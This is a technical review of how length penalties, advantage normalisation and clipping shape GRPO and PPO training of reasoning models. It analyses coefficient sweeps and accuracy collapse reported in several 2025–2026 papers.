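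Other limits of real models could make a shift larger than the formula implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained bigram models, which choose each token by looking only at the one before, with a reward for valid output and a weak KL penalty. Across eight random base models, nearly all output became valid, but its variety fell sharply and the policies moved away from the distribution they should ideally have matched. Even the bigram model closest to that distribution, on one standard measure, produced valid output only 43% of the time, so concentrating on a few reliably valid outputs earned more reward. A language model is far more flexible, but if it cannot fully separate two behaviours, it might also settle on one where the formula predicts a mixture.

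The optimum can be estimated without training, which helps separate the formula's errors from the optimiser's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 8,192 answers per prompt from the reference model and reweighted them exponentially by reward. Replacing R with R − αL in the weights would estimate mean length at any α and β from a single set of samples. The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small. At β = 0.01, an answer that scores 0.1 above another gets about 22,000 times its weight, so one or two of the 8,192 answers can determine the result.

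## Why can a tiny coefficient act as strongly as a large one?

The formula for the optimal policy uses the length coefficient α as the developer set it, but most training code rescales rewards or advantages before each update, which can change how much length affects the policy. The effect is greatest in GRPO, which divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. When the answers differ only in length, this division cancels the coefficient, so a weight of 0.01 changes the policy as much as a weight of 0.10.

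### How the weight cancels

Suppose a policy gives four wrong answers to a maths problem. Each earns 0 for correctness and loses wL/10,000 for length, where w is the weight on wrong answers and L is the number of tokens. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Length | Reward, w = 0.10 | Reward, w = 0.01 | Advantage at either weight |
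|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.020 | −0.002 | +1.07 |
| 3,000 | −0.030 | −0.003 | +0.53 |
| 4,000 | −0.040 | −0.004 | 0 |
| 7,000 | −0.070 | −0.007 | −1.60 |

Each reward lies −w(L − L̄)/10,000 from the mean, where L̄ is the mean length. The standard deviation of the rewards is w·s_L/10,000, where s_L is the standard deviation of the lengths. Dividing one by the other gives the advantage:

−(L − L̄)/s_L

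Both w and the 10,000 cancel out, so the pressure on length is the same at any positive w, however small. It disappears only at w = 0, where the four rewards are equal and every advantage is 0.

In real code, the jump is a little less abrupt. *EduAlign* (2025) notes that a weight shared by all the rewards cancels only while their spread exceeds a small tolerance, and that all advantages are zero below it. Other implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.0001, the four answers would keep 95% of their full advantages at w = 0.01 but only 16% at w = 0.0001.

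The cancellation mostly disappears when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose two of the four answers are correct and earn 1, and the two wrong ones have 2,000 and 7,000 tokens. The standard deviation is about 0.5 at either weight, because it comes mainly from the reward gap between right and wrong answers. The advantages of the two wrong answers differ by 0.096 at w = 0.10 and by 0.010 at w = 0.01, so the effect is roughly proportional to the weight. In the all-wrong group, the advantages of answers of those lengths differed by 2.67 at both weights.

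The overall effect therefore depends on how often every answer in a group is wrong. A policy that solves a problem 20% of the time gets all 16 answers wrong in 2.8% of groups. If the length limit is 8,192 tokens instead of 10,000 and answer lengths have a standard deviation of 1,500 tokens, raising w from 0.01 to 0.10 only about doubles the push towards shorter wrong answers, averaged over all groups for that problem. Lowering w from 0.01 to almost nothing removes only about a tenth of the push. If the policy solves the problem 70% of the time, about four groups in a billion are all wrong, and the push stays proportional to w.

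The same cancellation happens when every answer in a group is correct. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all 16 answers right in 44% of groups. If correct answers earn a bonus for brevity, the size of the bonus cancels in those groups. Applying a length term only to correct answers therefore removes the length pressure from all-wrong groups but not from all-right ones.

### A sweep from 0 to 0.10

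Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, blame this normalisation for collapse, a lasting fall in both length and accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, for 1,200 steps on maths problems, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. Correct answers earned 1 plus a brevity bonus of up to 0.3. The weight on wrong answers was 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, with mean tokens in brackets. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with a mean of 5,553 tokens.

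| Step | 0, run A | 0, run B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2 (5,142) | 87.8 (4,753) | 89.2 (4,666) | 88.0 (4,793) | 88.2 (5,111) |
| 400 | 88.6 (4,678) | 87.8 (2,778) | 87.8 (2,879) | 88.0 (3,366) | 86.8 (3,874) |
| 600 | 88.0 (3,937) | 80.6 (1,634) | 76.0 (1,598) | 83.8 (1,823) | 87.6 (2,912) |
| 800 | 87.0 (2,977) | 67.8 (970) | 65.4 (1,005) | 62.8 (832) | 82.8 (1,812) |
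| 1,000 | 87.8 (2,571) | 55.8 (984) | 62.4 (881) | 56.0 (594) | 67.8 (1,392) |
| 1,200 | 84.4 (2,255) | 59.6 (591) | 65.8 (901) | 61.8 (991) | 66.2 (1,453) |

All three runs with a positive weight collapsed, and so did one of the two runs at zero. Lee and colleagues describe a sharp boundary at zero and conclude that a length signal on wrong answers causes the instability, whatever its size. They attribute the collapse at zero to a different cause, which is that the bonus shortens correct answers too much.

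The sweep cannot establish a sharp boundary, because it has only one run at each positive weight. If the weight had no effect and one of the five runs stayed stable by chance, there would be a 40% chance that it was one of the two runs at zero. Run B's lengths also stayed within about 100 tokens of those of the run at 0.01 from step 200 to step 1,000.

Even run A was stable only on MATH-500. By step 1,200 its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a harder set of 674 problems, had dropped from 55.3% to 33.2%. Three other methods that Lee and colleagues class as collapsed scored between 30.1% and 32.5% on the same problems.

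### Does the cancellation explain the collapse?

The printed reward formula points the wrong way. For a wrong answer it gives

−w(1 − L/8,192)

which equals −w for an empty answer and rises to 0 at the length limit. Longer wrong answers therefore score higher. The appendix repeats the formula for each of the three positive weights. In their analysis, however, Lee and colleagues write the reward for a wrong answer as −wL, and their proof assumes that it falls with length. If the code matched the printed formula, all-wrong groups would have pushed the policy towards longer answers, and the proposed mechanism could not have shortened them.

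The trajectories fit the sign printed in the formula slightly better than the assumed sign. Among the three positive weights, answers were longer at higher weights at steps 200, 400 and 600, and the run at 0.10 was the last to lose accuracy. A penalty on long wrong answers should have had the opposite effect, or no effect where it cancelled out. But each weight had only one run, so the order could easily be chance, and the printed formula could contain a sign error.

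The other methods in the comparison raise a similar problem. Lee and colleagues report that all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, while only one of the six others did. The two groups also differ in other ways, so this is not strong evidence that the signal caused the collapses. The stable group includes GRPO trained on correctness alone, which has no length term. The collapsed methods include GRPO-LEAD, whose printed formula gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and ReCut, whose formula favours longer wrong answers. Only one of the formulas printed for the collapsed methods penalises long wrong answers. All of them give shorter correct answers a higher reward, as did the two runs at zero.

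Lee and colleagues also argue that advantages in all-wrong groups can grow without limit, so that rare groups produce extremely large updates, but their proof for two answers fails. In the appendix, they write the size of the advantage as the gap in length divided by twice the standard deviation of length, then let the standard deviation shrink to zero. With two answers, the standard deviation is always half the gap, so the gap shrinks too and the advantages stay at exactly 1 and −1, as their own formula for that case gives.

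Other work confirms that the two-answer case is bounded. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, note that dividing by the standard deviation of two rewards keeps only the sign of their difference. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, work through the reward pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) and get advantages of ±0.71 every time. (They use the version of the standard deviation that divides by one less than the group size, which gives 0.71 instead of 1.)

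The largest possible advantage grows with group size. *Cord* (2026), which leaves its own advantages unstandardised, points out that standardising gives a single outlier in a group of K answers a weight of about √K. For K = 16 the limit is √15, or about 3.9. An all-wrong group can therefore produce large advantages, but no larger than those in a group with a single correct answer.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. After normalisation, each token of difference affects the advantage more as answers become more similar in length. The push towards the shortest answer is therefore as strong in a group whose lengths vary by 10 tokens as in one whose lengths vary by 1,000. A plain penalty would have less effect as the differences shrank, but a normalised one does not weaken. It could keep shortening answers past the point where accuracy starts to suffer, and it applies equally to groups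 in which every answer is correct.

All-wrong groups may also have been less uniform than assumed above. The reward included 1 point for correct formatting, which required a boxed final answer, so an answer that reached the length limit before giving one would lose that point. If only some answers in a group lost it, the difference in formatting reward would dominate the standard deviation, and the effect of w would again be roughly proportional to its size.

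Another observation is hard to reconcile with the mechanism. In collapsing runs, the share of groups with identical rewards passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, and Lee and colleagues suggest using this as a warning sign. But these groups have zero advantage, so they exert no length pressure. They should also be very rare if every answer carries a length term, because the rewards can then tie only if the lengths do.

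The cancellation follows from the arithmetic, but whether it caused these collapses is an open question. Running each weight several times and checking the sign of the penalty could settle it. Lee and colleagues' remedy, which adjusts the brevity bonus during training, doesn't isolate the effect of the cancellation because it changes several things at once.

### Dividing by something else

Close scores from a learned reward model have a similar effect to ties. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages. Deducting 0.05 from the middle answer for its length would lower its advantage from 0 to −0.08 in the first group and to −0.71 in the second. With GRPO and a learned reward model, the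 same α therefore has a stronger effect on prompts where the answers are about equally good than on prompts where their quality varies.

One option is to subtract the mean and skip the division. In a diagnostic run with graded rewards, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* found that this made training faster and raised the peak reward. But when Liu and colleagues skipped the division while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, the model's output was correctly formatted 0% of the time, averaged over five runs, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO.

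Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The batch contains both right and wrong answers, so its standard deviation stays well above zero even when a group's is close to zero. If the batch standard deviation is 0.4, the wrong answers of 2,000 and 7,000 tokens in the first example differ in advantage by 0.125 at w = 0.10 and by 0.0125 at w = 0.01, so the effect of the length penalty is again proportional to w.

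In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested batch-wise normalisation with the simplest length penalty, which gives no reward to any answer over 4,000 tokens. This penalty has no coefficient, and its strength depends on the limit. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on competition maths. Under GRPO's normalisation, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers got shorter. Under batch-wise normalisation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher than under GRPO's, with answers of similar length. They compared one run of each on a test of 30 problems, so the gap could be partly noise. The paper's proof adds little, because its definition of bias includes any change in the scale of the advantages.

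The full DLER recipe also lets PPO-style updates raise a token's probability by up to 28% in one round, instead of 20%, and discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward. At the start of training, all 16 answers to nearly half of the prompts earned no reward, mostly because they ran over the length limit. With the full recipe, mean length across five maths benchmarks fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, while accuracy rose slightly on all five. More elaborate penalties than the cutoff shifted the balance between accuracy and length, but did not improve the trade-off. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters more than the form of the penalty. Their experiments support that for reasoning models with verifiable rewards, but don't show how much of the improvement came from normalisation alone.

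*GDPO* normalises each reward separately within the group before applying the weights. The weight on length can no longer cancel, because it multiplies a length advantage already scaled to a standard size. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, weighted by 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

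Cancellation might explain the flat response under GRPO, but not under GDPO. Liu and colleagues say the response is flat because staying under the limit is much easier than solving the problems. In their runs with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods. If even half the weight brings nearly every answer under the limit, increasing the weight further would change little. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers under both methods.

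Some penalties rescale length before GRPO applies its own rescaling. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) criticises Arora and Zanette's method for standardising lengths within each group, which fixes the spread of the penalty regardless of the actual lengths. Answers of 7,000 to 10,000 tokens then receive the same range of penalties as answers of 300 to 600. Because the coefficient sets the penalty per standard deviation, the same coefficient penalises each extra token ten times as heavily in the shorter group.

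### Scaling and clipping in PPO

PPO with a learned reward model largely avoids this cancellation, because it does not compare each answer with others to the same prompt. When PPO code also standardises advantages, it usually does so over the whole batch, where answers differ in quality as well as length. Other common steps can still change the effect of a given α.

The effect of reward scaling depends on whether the code subtracts the length term before or after scaling. Take the earlier pair of answers, with scores of 0.6 at 120 tokens and 0.9 at 240, and a standard deviation of 0.4. If the code divides the scores by the standard deviation first, they become 1.5 and 2.25, and the break-even coefficient rises from 0.0025 to 0.00625 per token. At α = 0.004, scaling therefore moves the longer answer ahead of the shorter one. If the code subtracts the length term first, scaling doesn't change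 the order of the answers, but it makes every difference in reward 2.5 times as large relative to the KL penalty. This has the same effect as cutting β to 40% of its value.

The standard deviation also changes during training. If the policy's scores become more uniform, dividing by the smaller standard deviation scales them up more, so a fixed α subtracted afterwards has less effect relative to them.

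Reward clipping replaces any score above c with c and any score below −c with −c. *ODIN* tried c = 2, c = 4 and no clipping in PPO. A suitable c raised the win score for answers close to the starting length, but in ReMax, a simpler algorithm than PPO, c = 1 hindered learning. Clipping also made the results less sensitive to β.

Clipping can let even a tiny α decide which answer gets the higher reward, or it can cancel α's effect, depending on whether the code clips before or after subtracting the length term. Suppose c = 2 and two answers score 3 and 5, and the better answer is longer. If the code clips first, both score 2, and any positive α then puts the shorter answer ahead. If it subtracts the length term first and both results are still above 2, clipping makes them equal and α has no effect. Clipping first also gives all answers below the lower limit the same score, so the shortest of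 them gets the highest reward.

When two answers tie except for the length penalty, GRPO magnifies the remaining difference in reward, but PPO does not. Suppose one answer is 200 tokens longer, with α = 0.00001 and β = 0.01. By the KL formula, the ratio of its probability to the shorter answer's is 82% of what it was under the reference model. Multiplying α by five would reduce that to 37%.

### PPO's own pressure on length

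Setting α to zero does not make PPO neutral about length. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trace a built-in pressure to the way PPO estimates advantages. The reward arrives at the last token, and generalised advantage estimation, the usual method, passes it back to earlier tokens with a weight that shrinks by a factor λ per step. At λ = 0.95, the value that *ODIN* used, the weights add up to at most 1/(1 − λ) = 20. If the code then averages over the answer's T tokens, the average advantage is about

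R / (T(1 − λ))

where R is the final reward minus the value network's last estimate. A 100-token answer gets an average of 0.20R and a 200-token answer 0.10R. When R is positive, the shorter answer receives more encouragement per token. When R is negative, the longer answer receives less discouragement. PPO therefore favours brevity after success and length after failure. At λ = 1 the average is R at any length, but errors in the value network then add noise that grows with length.

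Fatemi and colleagues tested the case of negative reward by using PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on four olympiad problems it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. The model's answers grew longer as the training loss fell. The team also used PPO, with no length penalty, to train the 1.5B and 7B models on eight maths problems. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model's answers shrank from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens, while its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%.

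GRPO did the opposite on unsolvable problems, where answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every reward was 0, so all advantages were zero and only the KL penalty remained. The answers probably shrank because shorter ones incur a smaller KL penalty. A run without a length coefficient can lengthen or shorten its answers depending on the algorithm and problem difficulty, so it is an unreliable baseline for judging a small α.

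The theory holds under fairly narrow conditions. The value network's estimate must change by less than about R/T from one token to the next, or its errors could outweigh the effect. For R = 1, that limit is 0.005 for a 200-token answer and 0.0001 for a 10,000-token answer. The code must also average the loss within each answer. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch instead removes the division by T and most of the pressure.

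Under those conditions, PPO can also mute an additive penalty. If the code subtracts αL at the last token and the value network still predicts about zero, R is r − αL, where r is the reward before the penalty. Dividing by the answer's length gives

r/L − α

so the penalty lowers the average by the same amount for long and short answers. Raising α would then do little to shorten answers until the value network had learned to predict the penalty. Charging α at each token may not be a safe alternative. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to stop early to limit the accumulated cost, and that a price that suits one problem may be wrong for another. They recommend relying on λ instead.

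They used rule-based rewards, and the pressure is harder to predict with a learned reward model. Its scores have no natural zero, so whether R starts out positive or negative can depend on an arbitrary constant. The value network gradually learns that constant, after which R mostly reflects whether an answer did better or worse than expected. In the RLCD runs by Singhal and colleagues, the average reward was well above zero before PPO, which should have favoured short answers if the value network started near zero. The answers still grew longer, so any such pressure was evidently weaker than the reward model's own bias towards longer answers.

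## Which sweeps found gradual change, and which found collapse?

Most sweeps on reasoning models found both gradual change and collapse. At mild settings, answers got shorter and accuracy barely moved, but at the harshest settings accuracy fell steeply. Results differed most for one formula, which produced mostly gradual change in the paper that proposed it but badly damaged a model when another team trained with it for longer.

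Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed that formula, which penalises length only in correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

1 − α · σ(z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's length exceeds the mean for correct answers to the same prompt. The logistic function σ keeps the deduction between 0 and α. The GR3 team reran this method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*.

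*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* adds a bonus for brevity instead, so a correct answer of L tokens earns 1 + α/√L. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, gave a correct answer the full reward of 1 only if it was at most 10% longer than the shortest correct answer the policy had given to that problem. Longer correct answers earned a smaller reward v, so a lower v meant a harsher penalty. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, penalised the number of segments in the reasoning rather than tokens. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained policies with several penalties at many strengths and compared their accuracy at different lengths.

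All these runs used verifiable rewards and algorithms closely related to PPO. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500 and mean tokens per answer, in the same order as the coefficients. The 1.5B and 7B models are the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models.

| Study | Reward for a correct answer | Model and training | Coefficient | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | 1 − ασ(z) | 7B, 100 steps | 0 / 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 92.7 / 92.3 / 92.1 / 88.3 / 83.3 | 3,340 / 3,259 / 2,824 / 1,978 / 1,719 |
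| Arora and Zanette | 1 − ασ(z) | 1.5B, 100 steps | 0 / 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 85.3 / 82.7 / 81.9 / 82.9 / 73.0 | 3,469 / 2,818 / 2,692 / 2,350 / 1,716 |
| Rerun by the GR3 team | 1 − ασ(z) | 1.5B, 800 steps | none / 0.01 / 0.2 | 87.2 / 76.0 / 60.5 | 5,788 / 1,349 / 1,265 |
| *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* | 1 + α/√L | 7B, 3,200 questions at 32 per step | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 8 / 10 | 91.2 / 90.0 / 90.3 / 91.3 / 89.0 / 88.5 / 78.9 | 2,015 / 1,977 / 1,744 / 1,906 / 2,009 / 1,362 / 816 |
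| *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* | 1 + α/√L | 1.5B, 3,200 questions at 32 per step | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 20 / 30 | 83.2 / 85.1 / 81.5 / 80.3 / 81.9 / 77.5 / 74.6 | 3,558 / 3,606 / 2,867 / 2,811 / 3,350 / 2,620 / 2,569 |
| Bian and colleagues | 1 if short, v if long | 1.5B, about 300 steps | v = 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 / 0 | 84.8 / 82.2 / 70.4 / 43.6 | 2,343 / 1,417 / 651 / 314 |
| Song and colleagues | 1, adjusted for the number of segments | Qwen2.5-14B, 150 steps | 0.005, with two weightings | steady under one, sharp fall under the other | shorter under the steady one |
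| Nohara and colleagues | several formulas | three models, 180 to 480 steps | a range for each formula | often highest at a middling length | wide range |

### Steady shortening, then a steep last step

In Arora and Zanette's sweep, every increase in α shortened the MATH-500 answers of both models. The 7B model's accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.1, then fell by about four points at 0.2 and another five at 0.4. The 1.5B model's accuracy fell by ten points between 0.2 and 0.4. Arora and Zanette suggest that at 0.4, answers shortened too quickly for the model to adapt. On the training problems, the penalty cut token use by up to half, with accuracy no lower than at the start of training.

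Part of that saving came from training itself rather than the penalty. With α at 0, training still cut the 7B model's MATH-500 answers from 4,044 tokens to 3,340, perhaps because the model had never been through reinforcement learning before. The α = 0.1 run used 15% fewer tokens than the α = 0 run, about half the 30% reduction that the paper reports against the starting model.

The effect of α on average length also differs greatly between easy and hard problems. On GSM8K (grade-school problems), the 7B model's answers fell from 943 tokens at α = 0.05 to 813 at 0.1, 249 at 0.2 and 106 at 0.4. The first doubling of α cut length by 14% and the second by 69%. On AIME 2024, the same model's answers were slightly longer at 0.4 than at 0.2, and accuracy stayed between 51% and 56% with no clear trend. (AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of two or three points means little.) A developer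 who tested only on AIME might conclude that α hardly mattered and miss the sharp drop between 0.1 and 0.2 on GSM8K.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* found a more abrupt change. Raising α from 1 to 5 lowered the 7B model's MATH-500 accuracy by two points and did not change its length. Raising α from 8 to 10 lowered accuracy by nearly ten points, cut length by 40%, and reduced the AIME score from 50.7% to 42.3%. Each figure averages three training runs, so a single unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the drop.

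The 1.5B model, trained on the same questions with the same formula, declined gradually up to α = 30. The team trained only on GSM8K, and believes those questions were so easy for the 7B model that it could drop about 90% of its reasoning and still answer correctly. It then reasoned less on harder tests too. Whether a given α causes a sharp fall can therefore depend on how easy the training problems are for the model.

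### The margin that protects correct answers

When a long correct answer earns no more than a wrong one, training stops protecting correctness. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and a plain penalty charges α per token to both. A correct answer of 8,000 tokens beats a wrong one of 500 only if

1 − 8,000α > −500α

which means α must stay below 1/7,500, or about 0.00013. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the total deduction has to stay below 1.

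Bian and colleagues removed this margin in one run by setting v to 0. If a prompt has 16 sampled answers, 12 correct but long and four wrong, all 16 earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. If one of the wrong answers were instead a short guess that happened to be right, it would earn 1, and training would discourage the 12 long correct answers exactly as much as the three wrong ones.

In that run, mean length fell from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 steps. MATH-500 accuracy fell from 81.0% before training to 43.6%, and AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 27.9% to 7.92%. In an appendix, Bian and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of a penalty for wrong answers. But wrong answers earned 0 at every value of v, and only the reward for long correct answers had changed.

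A moving length target made the loss of margin worse. In an earlier run of about 55 steps, the shortest correct answers seen so far averaged roughly 1,000 tokens by the end, while the policy's answers still averaged 6,300. With v at 0, nearly every correct answer would have received no reward at that point.

A fixed limit does much less damage. GR3 reports a run in which answers over about 4,000 tokens got no reward, so a long correct answer also earned no more than a wrong one. The 1.5B model still scored 86.5% on MATH-500, almost the same as without a penalty, because most of those problems can be solved within the limit. On AIME, its score fell from 41.0% to 32.5%. The damage therefore depends on how many correct answers lose their margin over wrong ones.

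### Why a positive margin is not enough

The margin rule compares finished answers, but a policy starts reasoning in a particular style before it has an answer that can be right or wrong. Training therefore depends on the average reward for each style. The next table uses Bian and colleagues' reward to compare a long style that is right 80% of the time with two shorter ones.

| Value of a long correct answer | Long, 80% correct | Short, 50% correct | Short, 20% correct |
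|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | **0.56** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | **0.50** | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | **0.50** | 0.20 |

At 0.5 the policy does better with short answers even if it loses 30 points of accuracy. At 0 it prefers any short style that is ever right. In general, the shorter style wins when

(accuracy of short style) / (accuracy of long style) > (reward for long correct answer) / (reward for short correct answer)

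The trained policies followed this pattern loosely. MATH-500 accuracy fell by 2.6 points when v went from 0.7 to 0.5, by 12 points at 0.3 and by another 27 at 0. The drop at 0.5 was probably small because the policy found short solutions that were nearly as reliable as its long ones. The runs at 0.3 and 0.7 resumed from earlier checkpoints, at steps 100 and 230, so the four results may not be entirely comparable.

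The same inequality explains why Arora and Zanette's models lost accuracy despite a proof that the penalty need not reduce it. For any α below 1, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one, so the best possible policy gives only correct answers. But the proof assumes the model can learn to solve every problem with certainty, and a real model has to trade reliability against length. At α = 0.4, a correct answer earns 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter than average and 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer. The shorter style therefore has the higher expected reward if it is more than 79% as accurate as the longer one. At α = 0.1, it has to be more than 95% as accurate.

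The bonus in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* is designed to keep a wide margin between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. Correct answers earn between 1 and 1.4, so even the longest earns a full point more than a wrong answer. A range of 0.6 to 1 would put the same pressure on length but cut that margin to 0.6. The team credits the wider margin for its method's gentler losses. However, the 7B model lost ten points at α = 10, where every correct answer earned over 1 point more than every wrong one.

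At that setting, a correct answer of 100 tokens earns 2.0 and one of 1,600 tokens earns 1.25, so short answers match the expected reward of long ones with only 63% of their accuracy. At α = 8, the threshold is 67%. This small difference doesn't explain why accuracy fell so suddenly, although the low threshold does explain why it was at risk. Perhaps many problems reached the point of switching to short answers at the same time.

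### A sharp fall at a fixed coefficient

Song and colleagues kept the coefficient fixed at 0.005 per standard deviation. They split each answer's reasoning into segments, sorted the segments into five groups by length, and penalised an answer for having more segments in a group than other answers to the same prompt. In one version the weights on the five groups fell from 1.2 for the shortest segments to 1.0 for the longest, and in the other they rose from 1.0 to 1.2.

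With REINFORCE, accuracy rose faster under the rising weights but peaked early and then dropped sharply, while under the falling weights it improved more steadily. The two rewards differ by at most 0.001 per standard deviation in any one group of segments. With ten answers per prompt, no answer can be more than about three standard deviations from the mean, so the penalty is at most about 0.08, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

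Song and colleagues argue that correctness dominates early in training and that the length term matters more later, when accuracy has mostly stopped improving. That could explain a late decline, but not why such a small reweighting would determine whether it happens. They show only one run of each version, so the difference may well be due to chance. The failure also differed from the one at v = 0, because the policy lost accuracy without becoming concise. With GRPO, neither version collapsed.

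### When some shortening helps

Strengthening the penalty can also raise accuracy before lowering it. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with matched settings and found that accuracy often rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or declined. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the best penalised policy scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 at about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised policy scored 19.5% at over 12,000. The pattern also appeared on coding problems. It did not hold for every model, since the unpenalised Qwen3-1.7B matched or slightly beat its best penalised version. GR3's own sweep had a similar shape, with moderate penalties scoring higher than none.

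To find out why, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. For policies that wrote more, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but individual answers also differed from it more often. Beyond a certain length, this extra variation cancelled the benefit. A moderate penalty can therefore raise the accuracy of a single answer, but a user who takes a majority vote over many answers might still prefer the policy that writes more.

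All runs in a comparison had the same number of steps. A policy with long answers may need more steps to learn to use them well, so the peak might move with further training. For the other sweeps, "no loss compared with α = 0" is a weak test, because a coefficient can pass it and still be well past the best value.

### Why the rerun collapsed

At α = 0.2, Arora and Zanette's 1.5B model scored 82.9% on MATH-500 with 2,350 tokens per answer, while the rerun scored 60.5% with 1,265. Even at 0.01, a fifth of the smallest positive value in the original sweep, the rerun scored only 76.0%. One of the rerun policies, asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, wrote a single garbled line of trigonometry and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. On AIME, however, both rerun policies scored about 41%, as did the run without a penalty.

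Both teams used the same base model, so it cannot explain the difference. Short answers alone do not explain it either, because the policy trained with the 4,000-token limit averaged 1,438 tokens on MATH-500, close to the rerun's 1,349 at α = 0.01, but scored ten points higher.

Advantage normalisation is the most likely reason some sweeps found gradual change and others found collapse. Arora and Zanette deliberately left it out, while GR3 used GRPO's standard normalisation, which cancels the coefficient when every answer to a prompt is correct. When Arora and Zanette turned normalisation on as a test, length and accuracy both fell rapidly. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* also tried GRPO and abandoned it for the same reason.

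The rerun's results fit this explanation well. Increasing α twentyfold changed response length on MATH-500 by only 6%, as expected if the coefficient mostly cancels. Without normalisation, α = 0.01 could change a correct answer's reward by at most 0.01. All-correct groups are also common on easy problems and rare on hard ones, which would explain why results worsened on MATH-500 but not on AIME. This assumes that the rerun kept all-correct groups, which the team drops when it trains with GR3.

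The same assumption might explain why normalisation did not cause the same harm in Song and colleagues' GRPO runs. Those runs used dynamic sampling, which discards prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

The GR3 paper offers another explanation, which does not require normalised advantages. α sets the penalty per standard deviation of length, so as the policy's answers to easy problems become more similar in length, the penalty per token rises and the answers shrink further. This probably contributed to the fall at α = 0.2. At 0.01 the penalty would be 20 times smaller, so this effect can hardly have caused the fall there by itself.

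Longer training gave either mechanism more time. The penalty is relative to the policy's current mean length, so it keeps favouring shorter answers even after they have shortened. A policy that loses a little accuracy with each reduction can end up far from where it started. The eightfold difference in steps overstates the difference in training, though. Arora and Zanette made two updates per step at a learning rate of 0.000005, while the GR3 team's standard settings are one update per step at 0.000002. Multiplying total updates by learning rate, a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, gives a ratio of only 1.6.

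Nohara and colleagues also trained the same 1.5B model with Arora and Zanette's penalty, for 480 steps, and saw the same rise, peak and plateau as with other methods. If their version kept the original's unnormalised advantages, training for more steps is not enough to cause a collapse.

Chance may explain some of the gap between 76.0% and 60.5%, since the team reports one result for each α, and two runs with identical settings in Lee and colleagues' sweep ended 25 points apart. Chance is a less convincing explanation for why both penalised runs finished so far below 87.2%. The GR3 team's setup also differed from the original in other details. Its maths settings have no KL penalty, while the original had a weak one of 0.001, and its version of the formula takes the mean and standard deviation over all the answers in a group, not just the correct ones.

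An 800-step run with normalisation switched off would settle most of this. Until someone does one, the original sweep is good evidence about short training without normalisation, and the rerun is a reason for caution about using the same formula in ordinary GRPO code. The sharp drop in accuracy at the top of the original range does seem reliable, because *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* reran the method without GRPO's normalisation and also found a sharp drop at α = 0.4 with both model sizes.

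### What carries over to PPO with a reward model

With a learned reward model, the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers varies, so each pair of answers has its own break-even value of α. For a given difference in length, raising α cancels out small differences in quality first and large ones later.

The loss should therefore be more gradual than with verifiable rewards, at least on average over many prompts. The change did look gradual when Weng and colleagues swept GR3 with a learned reward model, but they used a relative of GRPO rather than PPO. Singhal and colleagues' failed PPO runs are a reason for caution.

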